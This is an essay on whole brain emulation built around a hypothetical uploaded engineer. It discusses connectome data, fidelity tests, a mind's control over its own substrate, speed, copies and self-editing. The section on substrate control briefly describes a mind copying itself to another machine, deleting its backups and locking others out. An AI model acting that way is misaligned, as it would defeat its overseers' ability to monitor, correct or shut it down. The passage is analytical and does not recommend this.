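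Researchers have both activity recordings and a wiring map for a piece of mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours over six days, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The results, published in 2025, cover about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The cube is also cut off from the rest of the brain, so anyone who runs a model of it has to invent the signals that would have come from outside.

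Mapping a whole mouse brain would be a much bigger job. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated it would cost $200–300 million to image a mouse's connectome and another $7–21 billion to proofread it. According to a later preprint, an AI system called PATHFINDER makes proofreading 84 times faster. If that held for a whole brain and costs fell in proportion, proofreading would cost $83–250 million, about as much as the imaging. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

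### Strengths, chemicals and learning

These maps leave out three things that a working mind needs.

They don't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another. In the fly model, every synapse has the same basic strength, although some excite the next neuron and others inhibit it. A 2021 study of mouse cortex measured the strength of synapses electrically, imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that bigger ones were reliably stronger. If this holds across the brain, researchers could roughly estimate a synapse's strength from a good enough image, without recording every cell.

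The maps also contain little information about neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond. Some of them reach neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Researchers tested how much this signalling matters in the worm by switching on neurons with light and measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome didn't predict, because chemicals carried them outside the synapses. No model of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. An emulation of Ruth without neuromodulators might have all her knowledge but be unable to become alert when something went wrong.

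A connectome is also a snapshot, so it doesn't show the rules by which synapses change with experience. Some of these changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions, which are hard to follow in living tissue. An emulation without learning rules might remember Ruth's first bridge but forget every phone call as soon as it ended. It would run without her brain, but it would have lost one of her most important abilities, so it wouldn't fully pass the test of independence.

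More computing power won't supply this missing information. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Mapping a brain's structure is likely to stay easier than recording its activity, because researchers can image dead tissue at their own pace. So the survey recommends learning how structure produces activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using what they learn to fill gaps in the data from bigger brains.

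### How to check that an emulation is faithful

A machine can behave like an animal without being an emulation of it. In 2024 researchers built a robot fish that could hold its position in a current by sight, as zebrafish larvae do. But nobody would call it an emulation of a fish, because its controller was a simplified network in which each unit stood for a whole population of neurons.

Matching brain activity is a stricter standard, especially when researchers test a model on recordings they didn't train it on. But a model can match the activity even if its internal mechanisms differ from the brain's. A 2025 model of mouse visual cortex learned from recordings to predict how neurons would respond to new films, without using a map of their connections. Even in a model that copies a brain's parts, different combinations of settings can produce nearly the same activity.

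Interfering with both systems is more revealing. If silencing a certain neuron stops a real fly from feeding, silencing its counterpart should stop the emulated fly too. A model that reproduces only the usual results of a process will tend to go wrong when somebody breaks part of the process. Shiu's team tested particular circuits this way, which is the main reason to take their result seriously. Zanichelli and colleagues want standard tests that combine such interventions with behaviour in a body, but the field doesn't have them yet.

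For a person, the checks would have to include memory. The survey points out that a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, while a true emulation would remember the event or admit that it didn't. Ruth's company could ask her sister for a few stories that appear in no letter or photograph, keep them from the technicians and see whether the emulation knew them. Because a destructive scan leaves nobody to compare the emulation with, the company would need to test Ruth thoroughly beforehand. It would need to do so more than once, because people give different answers on different days, and the emulation's answers should differ from Ruth's by no more than her own vary between tests.

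Most animal research can't yet show whether an emulation captures an individual. The worm forecasts used data pooled from hundreds of worms, which is suitable for studying worms in general but not for uploading a particular person. Flies could provide an early test. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, and some consistently prefer to turn left and others right. Researchers could record the preferences of twenty flies, map each brain, and give the maps to a second team that didn't know the preferences. A model based only on how flies behave in general would get about half of them right, so if the second team's emulations turned the way their originals did, they would have captured something about each fly.

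## When can an intelligence act on the substrate it runs on?

A mind acts on its substrate when it chooses to inspect, change, move or maintain the system it runs on. The choice matters because every mind, even a goldfish's, changes its substrate just by running. When Ruth, who runs on the company's server, learns a new contractor's name, some numbers change in the server's memory. She didn't choose to change them and couldn't say which ones changed, so this doesn't count as acting on her substrate.

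A mind's control over its substrate consists of at least six abilities: reading its own state, changing that state, understanding it well enough to make useful changes, moving or copying itself, maintaining and replacing the hardware, and preventing others from making changes. A mind can have some of these abilities without the others.

### Six abilities

Reading one's own state means finding out what the parts of one's substrate are doing. An emulation's state is a long list of numbers, such as the charge on each model neuron and the strength of each synapse. Ruth couldn't read this list by introspection, because a faithful emulation has the same powers of introspection as the original, and people can't feel their synapses. She could notice that she was tired or cross, but to see the numbers she would need a program that displayed them and permission to open it. Even then the numbers would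 keep changing as she read them, so she would do better to save a snapshot and study that.

Changing one's state means writing new numbers into the list. Computers treat writing as a separate permission from reading, which is why many office workers can open files that they can't edit. Some hardware might allow neither reading nor writing. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson supposes that uploads' brains would have extra wiring, so that someone could easily read out the current state and write in another. Somebody has to decide to include that wiring, though it seems a sensible feature. Changing oneself also carries an unusual risk, because Ruth couldn't undo an edit that stopped her running. She could try the edit on a copy first, or set a timer to restore her old version unless she cancelled it within the hour.

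An intelligence understands its own state well enough to change it usefully if it knows which edits would have the effect it wants. This understanding is probably the hardest of the six to acquire, and having a password is not enough to gain it.

Moving or copying oneself takes no such understanding, only a complete readout and another machine that can run it. If Ruth sent a copy of herself to a friend's machine, one Ruth would be running there while another was still checking loads on the company's server. To leave the server altogether, she would also have to delete the original and any backups.

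The hardware also needs power, cooling and spare parts. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, point out that AI systems are physical systems and so need energy and some way to deal with waste. They also argue that only living things, which actively maintain themselves, can be conscious. Whether or not that is right, living things do have a practical advantage. A human body heals its own cuts and gets hungry before it runs out of energy, while a server can't replace its own broken fan. Ruth could arrange repairs from her simulated office if she had some money and the right to send an electrician into the building, but at present the technicians handle all the maintenance.

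The last ability is keeping others from changing one's substrate. A skull does this fairly well, since anyone who wants to rewire a brain must first get hold of the body. An upload would have to rely on encryption, physical security or the law. Hanson expects uploads to be rather paranoid, because a thief who stole one copy of a mind could run millions of copies. He suggests that some would prefer a physical body with a "skull" that would destroy its contents if anyone broke in. A lock like that doesn't provide the other abilities. If Ruth's files were on a sealed machine and nobody, including her, had a key, she would be safe from other people's edits but unable to make any herself.

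### Access without understanding

Suppose the company gives Ruth the password to her own files, and she opens them hoping to fix her blind spot about wind loading. She finds a list of synapse strengths, none of them labelled as relating to wind. Even if the list were only as long as the one for the MICrONS cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which has 523 million synapses, reading one number a second without sleeping would take her more than sixteen years.

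In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish knowing how a piece of the brain is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Like Hanson, they suggest that researchers need only the first kind of knowledge to build an emulation: a database of low-level detail and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They think we could learn everything about the brain's parts and how they interact without finding out how these produce intelligence.

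Sandberg and Bostrom call this a hypothesis. It is encouraging for people who want to build emulations, because they can start before neuroscience is complete, but discouraging for an emulation that wants to improve itself. It implies that Ruth could be a perfect copy, with access to every part of herself, and still understand herself no better than she did when she had a brain. She knows what it's like to think about wind, but that doesn't tell her which of her synapses are involved. A neuroscientist with the same access could work out more than she could, but would still be limited by what neuroscience had discovered.

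Some changes to an emulation require very little understanding of it. Someone can speed up the whole emulation without knowing what any part of it is for. Imitating a drug requires more knowledge. If the emulation models the receptors on which a sedative acts, an uploaded person with access to her own emulation could alter how those receptors respond, get much the same effect, and switch it off immediately. She wouldn't need a full theory of the brain, just as doctors didn't need one to prescribe lithium, but besides access she would need to know what pharmacologists know about sedatives.

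Ruth could also use trial and error, so being able to read and change herself would be useful even if she didn't understand how her mind works. Hanson imagines people making crude changes and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point. Ruth could copy herself, alter one group of synapses in the copy and give it a hundred load calculations. She could keep the change if the copy did better than she did, or go back to the saved version and try something else if it did worse. A surgeon can't do this, because a patient can't be restored to an earlier state.

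It may not be much use, though. Most random changes to a working brain would make it worse, so Ruth would produce many damaged copies, each a mind that remembered being her, before she produced a good one. Her tests could also miss harmful changes they weren't designed to measure. A hundred load calculations might not reveal that a copy had become quicker because it no longer cared whether bridges fell down. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists measuring intelligence and testing changes among the inherent difficulties of repeated self-improvement by an AI, and Ruth would face both. If a change affected her judgement only after months of experience, she would have to give a copy that much experience to find out.

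Access might eventually lead to understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom think that even a complete parts list of a brain would be immensely useful to researchers, as genomes have been to cell biologists, and that a working emulation would be an ideal test bed for experiments. Researchers could stop, alter and restart an emulation as often as they liked, which would make neuroscience much faster. I don't expect this to help the earliest uploads, because the research could begin in earnest only once there was an emulation to study.

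### What people can already do to their brains

People can change their brains without being uploaded. A student who practises Spanish every evening changes her synapses, although she couldn't find the ones that changed. People drink coffee to stay awake, and it works because caffeine blocks the receptors for a chemical that makes them sleepy. Some people with severe epilepsy ask a surgeon to remove the tissue where their seizures start. They all choose the result they want, but the brain's own biology, a drug or a surgeon makes the physical change.

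People can also use neurofeedback, in which they watch measurements of their own brain activity and try to change it. Scientific American's *Brain training may boost immune response to vaccines* compares this to learning to lower one's heart rate by watching a heart monitor. The article covers a trial that Nitzan Lubianiker and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in January 2026. The Mental Elf's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?* describes the trial in more detail.

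Lubianiker's team randomly divided 85 healthy adults into three groups. Thirty-four tried to raise activity in the brain's reward network, particularly in the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in motivation and expectation. Another 34 trained a different network, and 17 had no neurofeedback. The people in training lay in a functional MRI scanner and tried mental strategies of their own choosing, such as recalling a past trip (Nature Asia, *Brain training may help boost the immune system*, 2026). Real-time feedback showed them how well each strategy was working, so they could adapt it or try another. Over four sessions, both training groups learned to raise activity in their target regions.

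Everyone then had a hepatitis B vaccination. The more people had raised activity in the ventral tegmental area, the more antibodies they tended to gain, with a correlation of 0.31 among the 60 participants analysed. This would explain only about a tenth of the variation in antibody gains, and it doesn't show that the brain activity caused them. The Mental Elf reports no significant difference in average antibody levels between the groups, which suggests that the training itself didn't greatly strengthen people's immune response.

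The evidence that people learned to steer their own brain activity is stronger than the evidence about vaccines. The participants didn't need to know where the ventral tegmental area was or what it did, but the researchers knew, and had chosen the region and built the display. The participants had to raise one number, whereas Ruth would have more numbers than she could read in a lifetime and nobody to tell her which to change.

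Other neurofeedback studies are less encouraging. In *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026) trained 25 healthy people over six sessions to lower activity in two brain regions, with raising it as the control condition, and found no training effects. The influence of performance on mood depended on how successful people felt, which fits the worry that neurofeedback sometimes works as a placebo. Even people who learn to change their brain activity don't always benefit. In studies covered by the review *Neurofeedback as an emerging rehabilitation strategy for Parkinson's disease*, patients learned to raise activity in regions that control movement, but the effects on their symptoms were mixed.

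A device can also make the adjustments. In deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and an implant sends electrical pulses through them. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ordinary, continuous kind doesn't respond to changes in brain activity, while the adaptive kind tracks a signal from the brain and adjusts the stimulation in real time. The signal is often the strength of a rhythm called beta, which is abnormally strong in people with the disease. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Neuromodulation in Neurodegenerative Disease* describes a simple rule with two thresholds. The implant increases the stimulation when beta stays above the upper threshold for a short time and reduces it when beta falls below the lower one.

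*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports a trial with 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who could tolerate two kinds of adaptive stimulation spent 30 days on each, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers wanted at least half the participants to keep nearly as many good hours a day as before, with symptoms under control and no troublesome involuntary movements. This happened for 91% of participants with the two-threshold rule and 79% with a single threshold. The single-threshold version also delivered 15% less electrical energy. The researchers chose the cutoff for these percentages, a loss of less than two hours a day, only after the fact. The percentages show that most people didn't get much worse, but not that they got better.

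Patients with such an implant have chosen to let a machine regulate part of their brains, but a clinic usually controls the machine's settings. *Real-world multicenter assessment of sustained clinical outcomes after digital deep brain stimulation* followed patients at 17 sites in the United States and Europe, and included a three-month trial of adjusting the settings over the internet. Remote adjustment can spare patients a tiring journey. It also lets someone in another building change how a patient's brain works, which used to be much harder.

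### Five minds compared

The table lists these abilities alongside independence of a past substrate. A mind has this independence if it would keep running whatever happened to the substrate it came from. The upload with full access has its own passwords, controls its hardware and can lock everyone else out. The program in the last row never had a brain and has always run on one computer, which it manages by itself, including ordering spare parts.

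| Mind | Independent of the substrate it came from? | Read its state | Change its state | Understand it | Move or copy itself | Maintain its hardware | Keep others out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | No | A little | Some | A little | No | Some | Mostly |
| Person with an adjustable implant | No | A little more | More | A little | No | Some, with a clinic's help | Less than before |
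| Upload locked out of its files | Yes | No | By learning | A little | No | No | No |
| Upload with full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | As far as science allows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that never had a brain | No | Yes | Yes | Depends how it was made | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The upload locked out of its files is independent of its original brain but has hardly any control over what it runs on now, less than an ordinary adult has over their brain. Ruth can still learn, because a faithful emulation learns as the brain did. But the coffee in her simulated office will wake her up only if a technician has programmed it to, and she can't go to a chemist for something stronger.

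The program was never an upload, yet it has more control over its substrate than any human has ever had over a brain. It still isn't independent of the substrate it came from, because it would stop running if someone destroyed its only computer, just as an adult would die if someone destroyed her brain. It could become independent by copying itself to a second machine, but it isn't independent until it does.

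Such a program wouldn't necessarily understand itself. If people had written it line by line and explained what each part was for, it could read their explanations. If it were a large neural network, it would find millions or billions of weights, which might mean as little to it as Ruth's synapses mean to her.

The same point holds for people, so it doesn't depend on a program, which somebody might consider too unlike a person to settle a question about uploads. It holds for Ruth if she gets the controls halfway through gradual replacement, when she still needs the living half of her brain. A person with an implant is a much more modest example.

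A mind can stop needing its brain without gaining any control over its new substrate. It can also control much of its substrate and still be unable to survive losing it.

### Doesn't uploading at least make access easier?

One objection is that this underrates the advantages of being digital. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, says that digital minds are "much easier to modify" than biological ones and can improve themselves far more easily. It is more cautious about uploads, saying that at least minor upgrades would probably be possible but leaving open whether larger ones would be very hard. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to a mind's motivations among the ways digital minds might improve themselves.

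If a mind consists of numbers in ordinary computer memory, people can read it without opening a skull and change one synapse without touching the ones beside it. They can also undo the change, which may be the biggest advantage. Unlike a patient who regrets brain surgery and can't get the tissue back, an upload who regrets an edit can return to yesterday's version, although that means forgetting today.

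The objection is strongest for an emulation on a general-purpose computer. If Ruth ran on silicon devices with no data port, her mind would be as hard to read as any brain, and if she ran on mortal hardware, nobody could usefully copy what she had learned to another machine.

Even there, uploading makes access easier for whoever has the password, who may not be the upload. A commenter on *3. Uploading* imagines researchers with "full read/write access to a human brain emulation" who edit, monitor and control the person inside, hoping to make a safer mind than they could build from scratch. The commenter admits the idea is "pretty dystopian". Only the researchers in this scenario have the access that the objection promises.

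The objection also applies to only some of the six abilities. Uploading to an ordinary computer makes a mind technically easier to read, change and copy. It doesn't by itself help anyone understand that mind better, and it makes two of the abilities harder to keep. Ruth's body used to do much of its own maintenance, and her skull kept strangers out of her brain. She now needs other arrangements for both, which the company made before she woke up.

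If most companies gave uploads their own passwords, most uploads would have a good deal of control, and Ruth's sister could reasonably guess that Ruth did too. But she would be guessing about the company's policy, and she could check her guess only by asking what Ruth was allowed to do.

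## Does uploading make a mind more intelligent?

Even if the company gave Ruth every password it has, she would be no better an engineer on her first morning as an upload than she was before the scan. If the emulation started solving problems she had never been able to solve, the technicians would have reason to suspect a mistake in the model.

Making an emulation of Ruth more accurate wouldn't make it cleverer than she is. A crude emulation might be worse than Ruth at load calculations, and better modelling would only bring it up to her level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible, and neither is ordinary reproduction, since improving the way people conceive doesn't produce more intelligent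 children.

In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Robin Hanson compares brain emulation to running an old program on a new computer, using an emulator that makes the new machine look like the old one. An accountant who runs a 1993 payroll program this way gets the same program, including its bugs. It calculates tax no better than before, though it may run faster and she can open ten copies of it.

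An upload could gain in speed, in number of copies or in quality of thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises a similar division from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. The notes compare the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

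### Speed

A year has 8,760 hours, so at 1,000 times human speed a subjective year takes 8.76 hours. Ruth could start at nine in the morning and finish a year's work by a quarter to six. A subjective century would take 36.5 days. Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom on minds much faster than ours. He says an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The second figure is about right, because eight hours times a million is 913 years. His claim that the 10,000-times emulation could watch a falling teacup for several hours is less accurate. A cup dropped from a height of one metre lands in under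 half a second, which would be about an hour and a quarter for that emulation.

The outside world would seem very slow to Ruth too. At 1,000 times human speed, a network delay of 0.1 seconds feels like 100 seconds. If she asks a contractor a question and he thinks for three seconds, she waits 50 minutes. If his answer lasts a minute, she listens for nearly 17 hours. In *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy, 1994), Hanson predicts that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast uploads. They would also find computers less useful. A spreadsheet that recalculates in one second would take more than a quarter of an hour for Ruth, and she might prefer to do the sum herself.

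These delays limit how much a faster mind can speed up a project. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the limit for a program that runs on several processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can be shared among *n* processors, the whole program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. The same formula applies to any job in which one part goes *n* times faster and the rest takes as long as before.

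Suppose a bridge design takes 100 days. Ten are spent on wind-tunnel tests, site visits and a council meeting, which have to happen at ordinary speed, and the other 90 are spent on thinking. At 1,000 times human speed, Ruth does the thinking in 0.09 days, or just over two hours, so the project takes 10.09 days, a gain of about 9.9 times. The formula gives the same result: *f* is 0.9 and *n* is 1,000, so the gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009). If Ruth could think infinitely fast, the project would still take ten days and the gain would be only 10 times.

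This table shows how many times faster a whole project goes.

| Share of the project at ordinary speed | Mind 10 times faster | Mind 1,000 times faster | Mind 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The ten slow days would also feel to Ruth like more than 27 years, unless somebody paused her or slowed her down.

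So a mathematician would gain far more from a fast emulation than a farmer would. Some uploads could reduce the delays by acting on a smaller scale. Hanson calculates that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than ours, and that a brain fast enough to control it could fit inside its head. Other uploads could work in a virtual world that runs at their pace. Ruth could test her bridge in a simulated wind tunnel within minutes, but the result would only be as good as the simulation's model of wind.

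### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so he doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. He then distinguishes two kinds of runaway progress that people often merge. In an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a more intelligent one still. In a speed explosion, machines running on faster hardware use their extra speed to design even faster hardware.

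Suppose designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and move onto the faster computers after each doubling. In calendar time, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. The designers get faster without becoming more intelligent. An intelligence explosion could also happen without any gain in speed, if each generation took two years to design a more intelligent successor. Chalmers therefore calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent.

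Chalmers also considers what would happen if each generation were both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which would take slightly less than four years, the machines would be 1,024 times faster and about 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the 10% gains, they would still be 1,024 times faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers acknowledges that physics would stop this process before it reached infinity.

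In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the computer scientist Hutter asks what anyone would notice if a simulation changed speed. Ruth wouldn't notice if she and her simulated office sped up together, just as she wouldn't notice if both slowed down. If she looked at the outside world after speeding up, however, people there would seem slower "but not dumber".

People outside would see the uploads speed up. For a while they could record what the uploads did and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, partly because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it, and a fast society would have good reasons to compress its information. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. That is plausible, but it also means that an onlooker who could no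 longer follow the uploads would have no evidence that they had become more intelligent.

If only Ruth were sped up, she would have more time to think about each thing she saw. Hutter expects this to improve her decisions, at least until she ran out of useful information. If only her surroundings were sped up, she would have more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter therefore thinks it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

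The difficulty comes mostly from deadlines. A chess player usually plays better with an hour for each move than with a minute, so a player who thinks faster will look stronger on the same clock. Likewise, fast Ruth can give a contractor a much better answer on the telephone. Speed increases intelligence if we measure it by what a mind achieves in a fixed amount of outside time, but not if we measure it by what a mind could work out with as long as it liked. Ruth's blind spot about wind loading counts against her even on the second measure, because she could spend a thousand years rechecking a bridge and never think of the wind.

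Speed might even make a mind worse. Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad or become less able to learn. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's later book on emulations, points out that a faster emulation would also age mentally faster. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years take less than four months. Ruth was 58 when the company scanned her, and after a fortnight at that speed she would have 96 years of experience. If the emulation left out biological ageing, she might avoid a 96-year-old's failing memory, but nobody knows how well a human mind would work after several centuries of experience.

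### Copies

A thousand copies of Ruth at ordinary speed do as much thinking in an hour as one Ruth running a thousand times faster. If the city had a thousand bridges to inspect, each copy could take one. But the copies couldn't finish a single long calculation a thousand times faster if each step needed the result of the last. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which a person at ten times normal speed would do in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one.

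The notes suggest that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, without spending time on meetings. A group's main advantage is that its members know different things and approach problems differently. Copies of one person would have little of this variety, at least at first, and Hanson warns that this could put them at a disadvantage in creative work. A thousand copies of Ruth could catch each other's slips in arithmetic, which happen at random, but they would all approve the same unsafe bridge design because their errors of judgment wouldn't be independent.

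Copying is most useful for avoiding the time and expense of training. Sotala notes that a person usually needs two or three decades before doing productive work, and that raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 in 2010. A new copy of Ruth would already have all her career experience and need only hardware. The company could also copy her when she was rested and keen, delete the copy when it got tired, and start again from the same snapshot. The company would then have an engineer who always worked as well as Ruth does on a good day, but no better.

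Adding minds doesn't reliably produce more discoveries. Hutter thinks a bigger society of uploads could invent more each year, but sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and one who worked on graphene describes having to make every experiment more complicated than the last. The estimate is shaky, because any list of great discoveries includes only a limited number. But if either explanation is right, a million Ruths would achieve much less than a million times as much as one.

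Sotala separates intelligence from a broader ability to achieve goals, which also depends on allies and resources. By this distinction, copying lets the Ruths achieve more as a group, provided they cooperate, but makes none of them more intelligent. If the company instead chose the best wind engineer from 10,000 volunteers and copied her, it would have better staff, but nobody's mind would have improved.

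### Quality

Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. A dog sped up a thousandfold still couldn't do long division. To make an upload more intelligent in this sense, someone would have to change how it thinks.

Sotala's survey suggests many ways an upload could improve its thinking. It could replace a slow mental process with a more efficient one, or edit the habits of thought that lead people to answer an easier question than the one they face. It could use spare processors as extra working memory and follow more trains of thought at once. It could also add new mental modules, which are parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. Human vision, for example, recognises a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light. A module for reading software might recognise just as directly that two very different programs do the same thing. Another might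 let Ruth see wind pressure on a bridge as easily as she sees colour.

None of these gains comes automatically with better hardware. If the company moved Ruth to a computer with twice the memory, a faithful emulation would leave the extra memory empty, because nothing in the model of her brain would use it.

The best evidence that redesign could bring large gains comes from ordinary software. Sotala cites a report to the US president which found that performance on a production-planning problem improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But people wrote those algorithms and knew what each step was for, whereas nobody wrote Ruth, so the example is more encouraging for an AI that people designed than for an upload. Sotala accepts that many of the listed advantages depend on minds being easy to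 understand and modify, and that this may be harder with uploads.

Hanson thinks early uploads would be very hard to improve. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, or "ems", he assumes that brains remain poorly understood and that nobody can usefully reorganise an em "beyond a limited set of tweaks". In his Extropy essay, he notes that evolution has mostly left the brain's old, complicated systems alone and added new parts around them. Programmers often treat old software the same way because they don't dare change the original.

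A critic on a mailing list objected that the brain is highly modular, with separate parts for different kinds of memory and learning, so an em could keep its important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson answered that the evidence didn't show the brain to be any more modular than most software, and that expecting it to be vastly easier to modify "just sounds like wishful thinking". Hanson's argument is stronger, because knowing which part of a brain handles speech helps a surgeon avoid it but doesn't show how to make anyone more eloquent.

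His claim applies only until people understand brains better, though, and that might not take much calendar time. Researchers who were fast uploads could do a century's work in 36.5 days. If they were experimenting on other emulations, which can also run fast, hardly any of the work would have to happen at ordinary speed. Hanson says the era of uploads would end once people could substantially modify brains, and that it might last a long time, "at least subjectively". Ruth could wait a subjective lifetime for a useful edit and still get it within a month.

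Bostrom thinks each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, and this is one way that might happen. But the researchers would still have to discover the edits, and somebody would have to make them.

### Edits that change what a mind wants

In Hans Moravec's story about a patient who uploads, the patient edits boredom first. Sotala also counts freedom from boredom and fatigue as an advantage. But boredom is part of what stops an engineer from checking the same bolt all afternoon, so an upload without it might get more done or might waste time on needless repetition.

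Sotala warns that editing one's own motives could go wrong in two ways. The first is wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it believes it is achieving its goals when it isn't. An upload upset by the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive, and then have no wish to undo the edit because nothing would seem wrong. The second is that a mind might become less able to pursue what it originally wanted, even without any delusions.

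A mind could edit itself by small steps into a state it would once have rejected. Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes someone who would hate to be blissful all the time but who, after a bad day, edits their brain to feel slightly better. The edited person finds permanent bliss a little less repellent and makes another change. Each decision is reasonable by the person's standards at the time, but the edits gradually change those standards.

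The essay adds that competition could push minds the same way. In an experiment that began in 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied faster and no longer needed their other genes. Sotala fears that minds free to edit themselves would similarly shed friendship, play and whatever else didn't help them compete. The comparison is alarming but rather loose, because only copying speed mattered in Spiegelman's dish, while uploads would live under laws and deal with customers, some of whom might prefer uploads that still had friendships.

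A change of values isn't always damage. Most people's values change between the ages of 15 and 40, and few would want the old ones back. But we can't judge whether an edit is safe by whether the upload regrets it, because a wireheaded upload wouldn't regret its edit either.

A better safeguard is to ask somebody who hasn't had the edit. If Ruth tried the edit on a copy first and the copy became cruel or strange, she could notice because she would still have her old standards. Sotala mentions formal proofs as another safeguard, but proving that an edit preserved Ruth's goals would require a precise statement of those goals, which nobody could extract from a list of synapse strengths.

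Testing edits on copies of a mind could raise serious moral problems. Sotala describes creating thousands or even millions of copies and deleting those with harmful or useless changes. Suppose one edit in a thousand is an improvement and each copy needs a subjective month of testing. On average, there would then be 999 failed copies for every improvement, and together they would have lived for about 83 subjective years. Some would be confused, frightened or in pain, or at least would behave as if they were. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status. If these copies did, testing them would be much more like experimenting on people than debugging software.

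Ruth could consent in advance, and some uploads might not mind deletion. Hanson imagines people who would regard it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their memories from after the last copy was made. This view is easier to accept for a copy that has lived an hour than for one that has lived a year. An edited copy might also withdraw Ruth's consent. The company could store failed copies instead of deleting them, so that they might be repaired later, but this wouldn't make up for anything they had already suffered.

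### Getting smarter without uploading

A mind could become more intelligent without being uploaded. Chalmers lists genetic changes, drugs, surgery, education and implants as possible ways to make a brain more intelligent. He adds the "extended mind", the idea that a person's thinking can include the tools they rely on. On this view, improving a person's surroundings could also make their mind more capable.

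Ruth had some access to all three kinds of gain before the company scanned her. A calculator sped up her arithmetic but didn't help her judgement. She couldn't copy herself, but she could hire junior engineers and teach them her methods. Each course she took changed the quality of her thinking, though only about one subject.

Uploading would make some gains much larger. Bostrom estimates that digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons, a speedup no drug will give a brain. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core is at best a first stage, because the brain's speed and architecture would eventually limit it. He may be right, but that first stage still enhances people who depend on their brains.

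An ordinary two-week course on wind loading would have corrected Ruth's blind spot before she met the company. At 1,000 times human speed, she could finish the course in about twenty minutes, but she would have to know that she needed it.

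## Does an uploaded intelligence have to be conscious?

The company could test whether the course on wind loading had worked by giving Ruth another bridge to check. The result wouldn't show whether the course had bored her, or whether she had felt anything at all.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) adopts a common definition of intelligence based on what a system can do: the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A system is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a brick. We can agree that an ant that learns its way home across a desert is behaving intelligently while disagreeing about whether it is conscious.

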